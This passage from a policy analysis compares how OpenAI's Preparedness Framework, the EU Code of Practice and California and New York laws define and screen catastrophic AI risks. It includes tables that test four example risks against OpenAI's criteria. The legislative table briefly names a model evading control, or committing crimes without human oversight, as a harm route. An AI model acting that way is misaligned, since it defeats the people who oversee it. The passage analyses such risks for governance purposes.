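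The code's definition of irreversibility includes permanent changes and "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This is broader than OpenAI's "irremediable", and would cover a hospital system's loss of skills that take twenty years to rebuild. Irreversibility also carries less weight in the code than it does for OpenAI. A company may treat a risk as systemic even if people could easily reverse the harm, and the code doesn't specify how to weigh irreversibility against other factors, such as speed. If in doubt, signatories should interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm.

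A company can treat risks on the same list differently. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. It includes harmful manipulation, so European rules have brought back much of what the company's own screen removed. But OpenAI estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand.

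The companies also decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET notes that they must set these limits before they test a model, which should stop them from becoming more tolerant just before a release. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only in limited circumstances.

### Thresholds in American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm and partly by how it comes about. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

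| Rule | Size of harm | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Through a capability that passes the other four tests |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
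| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction; conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | Four specified risks, plus any others the company identifies |

OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. A company could therefore decide that a capability isn't severe enough for its own framework and still have to address it under state law. California's lower threshold makes some sense because its requirements are lighter. The state mostly requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, while OpenAI's framework can stop a release.

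California's phrase "single incident" excludes a lot of harm. If scammers used a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. The same losses from one automated attack on a bank could count.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, summarises the evidence on emerging risks from general-purpose AI under the headings of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread adoption, such as changes in employment and a loss of human autonomy, and has a different meaning in European law. The report doesn't use thresholds or rank the risks. It resembles the Carnegie Mellon summary sheets, but without the panel, and leaves governments to set the priorities.

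### What happens to the four example risks

OpenAI has not published its reasoning for most of the risks it leaves out, so the verdicts below are judgements based on the wording of its tests. The last row shows how each risk fares under the EU code.

| Test | Engineered pathogen | Fraud | Concentration of power | Synthetic media and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
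| Measurable | Passes | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Severe | Passes | Only if losses are added together | Hard to express in deaths or dollars | Hard to express in deaths or dollars |
| Net new | Passes | Doubtful | Arguable | Depends on the description |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| EU code | Specified | Possibly manipulation | Given as an example | Partly manipulation |

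Only the pathogen case meets all the criteria. A model that helps a novice make a known virus would let a new group of people cause mass deaths, and OpenAI can test directly whether a model gives that help.

Whether fraud counts as severe under OpenAI's framework depends on whether losses from separate crimes are added together, and the framework has no rule about this. If AI added $50 billion a year to global fraud losses, the added losses would total $200 billion after four years, which is severe by OpenAI's definition, but no single scam or criminal group would come close. Even if fraud counted as severe, it would have trouble meeting the "net new" criterion, because scammers were already stealing enormous sums in 2021. Somebody could reply that AI lets one person run thousands of personalised scams at once, which is new in scale and cost.

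Concentration of power fails the screen mainly because it is hard to measure. How much power a model gives its owner depends on who the owner is, how far behind the competitors are, and whether courts and voters can still resist. A test of the model alone can't measure these things. The risk easily meets the final criterion, since a regime that nobody can remove is about as irremediable as a harm can be, but a strong result on one criterion can't make up for failing another. OpenAI tracks one possible route to such power, AI that speeds up AI research, though its stated concern there is mainly losing control of the AI.

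Slow damage to trust also fails OpenAI's measurability criterion. OpenAI needs a test of the model that closely tracks the eventual harm, but pollsters measure trust in courts by surveying the public, usually after a model is in use. OpenAI could test how many people mistake a model's fakes for genuine recordings, but it couldn't tell much from the result about whether jurors will stop believing evidence, which also depends on court procedure, news coverage and politics.

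Whether this damage is "net new" depends on how somebody describes it. "People trust the courts less" fails, because that was happening in many countries long before 2021. "One person with $100 can produce a thousand convincing recordings of a crime that never happened" would probably pass, because both the cost and the scale are new. But this second description is of a capability, which would still have to cause a loss of trust. Measurement is therefore the more serious obstacle, since rewording the risk doesn't make the damage easier to measure. Gradual damage would also be unlikely to pass the last test without good evidence that trust could not recover.

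Under the EU code, only the pathogen is certain to get its own assessment. Mass deception of voters or bank customers could count as harmful manipulation. A general loss of trust that nobody intended would fit that category less well, because the definition requires strategic distortion, though a company could still identify it as a risk to democratic processes. Criminals can produce both fraud and fakes with older or smaller models, so a company could argue that neither is specific to the most advanced capabilities, as a systemic risk must be. Concentration of power is easier to connect to the most advanced models, but each company decides whether to examine that risk.

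### For and against narrow screens

The best reason for a narrow screen is that people can act on it. A company with 20 evaluators can assign almost seven to each of three risks, but less than one to each of 24. Engineers know what to test before a release, and outsiders can check whether they tested it. A threshold that a company sets in advance is also harder to argue away when a profitable model is ready. With a weighted sum, managers could let a model's good record on bias and privacy offset its skill with pathogens, but under OpenAI's framework a High rating for biology requires safeguards whatever the model's other qualities.

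Narrow screens also suit irreversible harms. A company can watch for scams after release and respond to them, but it needs to know before release whether its model can help someone make bioweapons. This justifies testing for some risks first, even if others do more damage in an average year.

The main objection is that the criteria can exclude a risk for reasons unrelated to how bad it is. Requiring a good test of the model favours harms that reach victims directly from a model over harms that depend on how institutions respond. It also gives a company little reason to develop better measurements for the risks it has excluded. OpenAI's research categories partly address this by committing the company to study risks it can't yet measure well, but they don't include persuasion or concentration of power.

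High thresholds have a similar problem. Ten capabilities that could each cause 900 deaths would all be excluded because none is severe under OpenAI's definition, although together they could cause 9,000. OpenAI points out that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. That is a fair reply if that work is equally rigorous, but for persuasion it seems to be less rigorous. Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "High" for persuasion after safeguards. The policies that replaced this rule forbid certain uses of OpenAI's products, but they set no level of persuasive ability at which the company must withhold a model.
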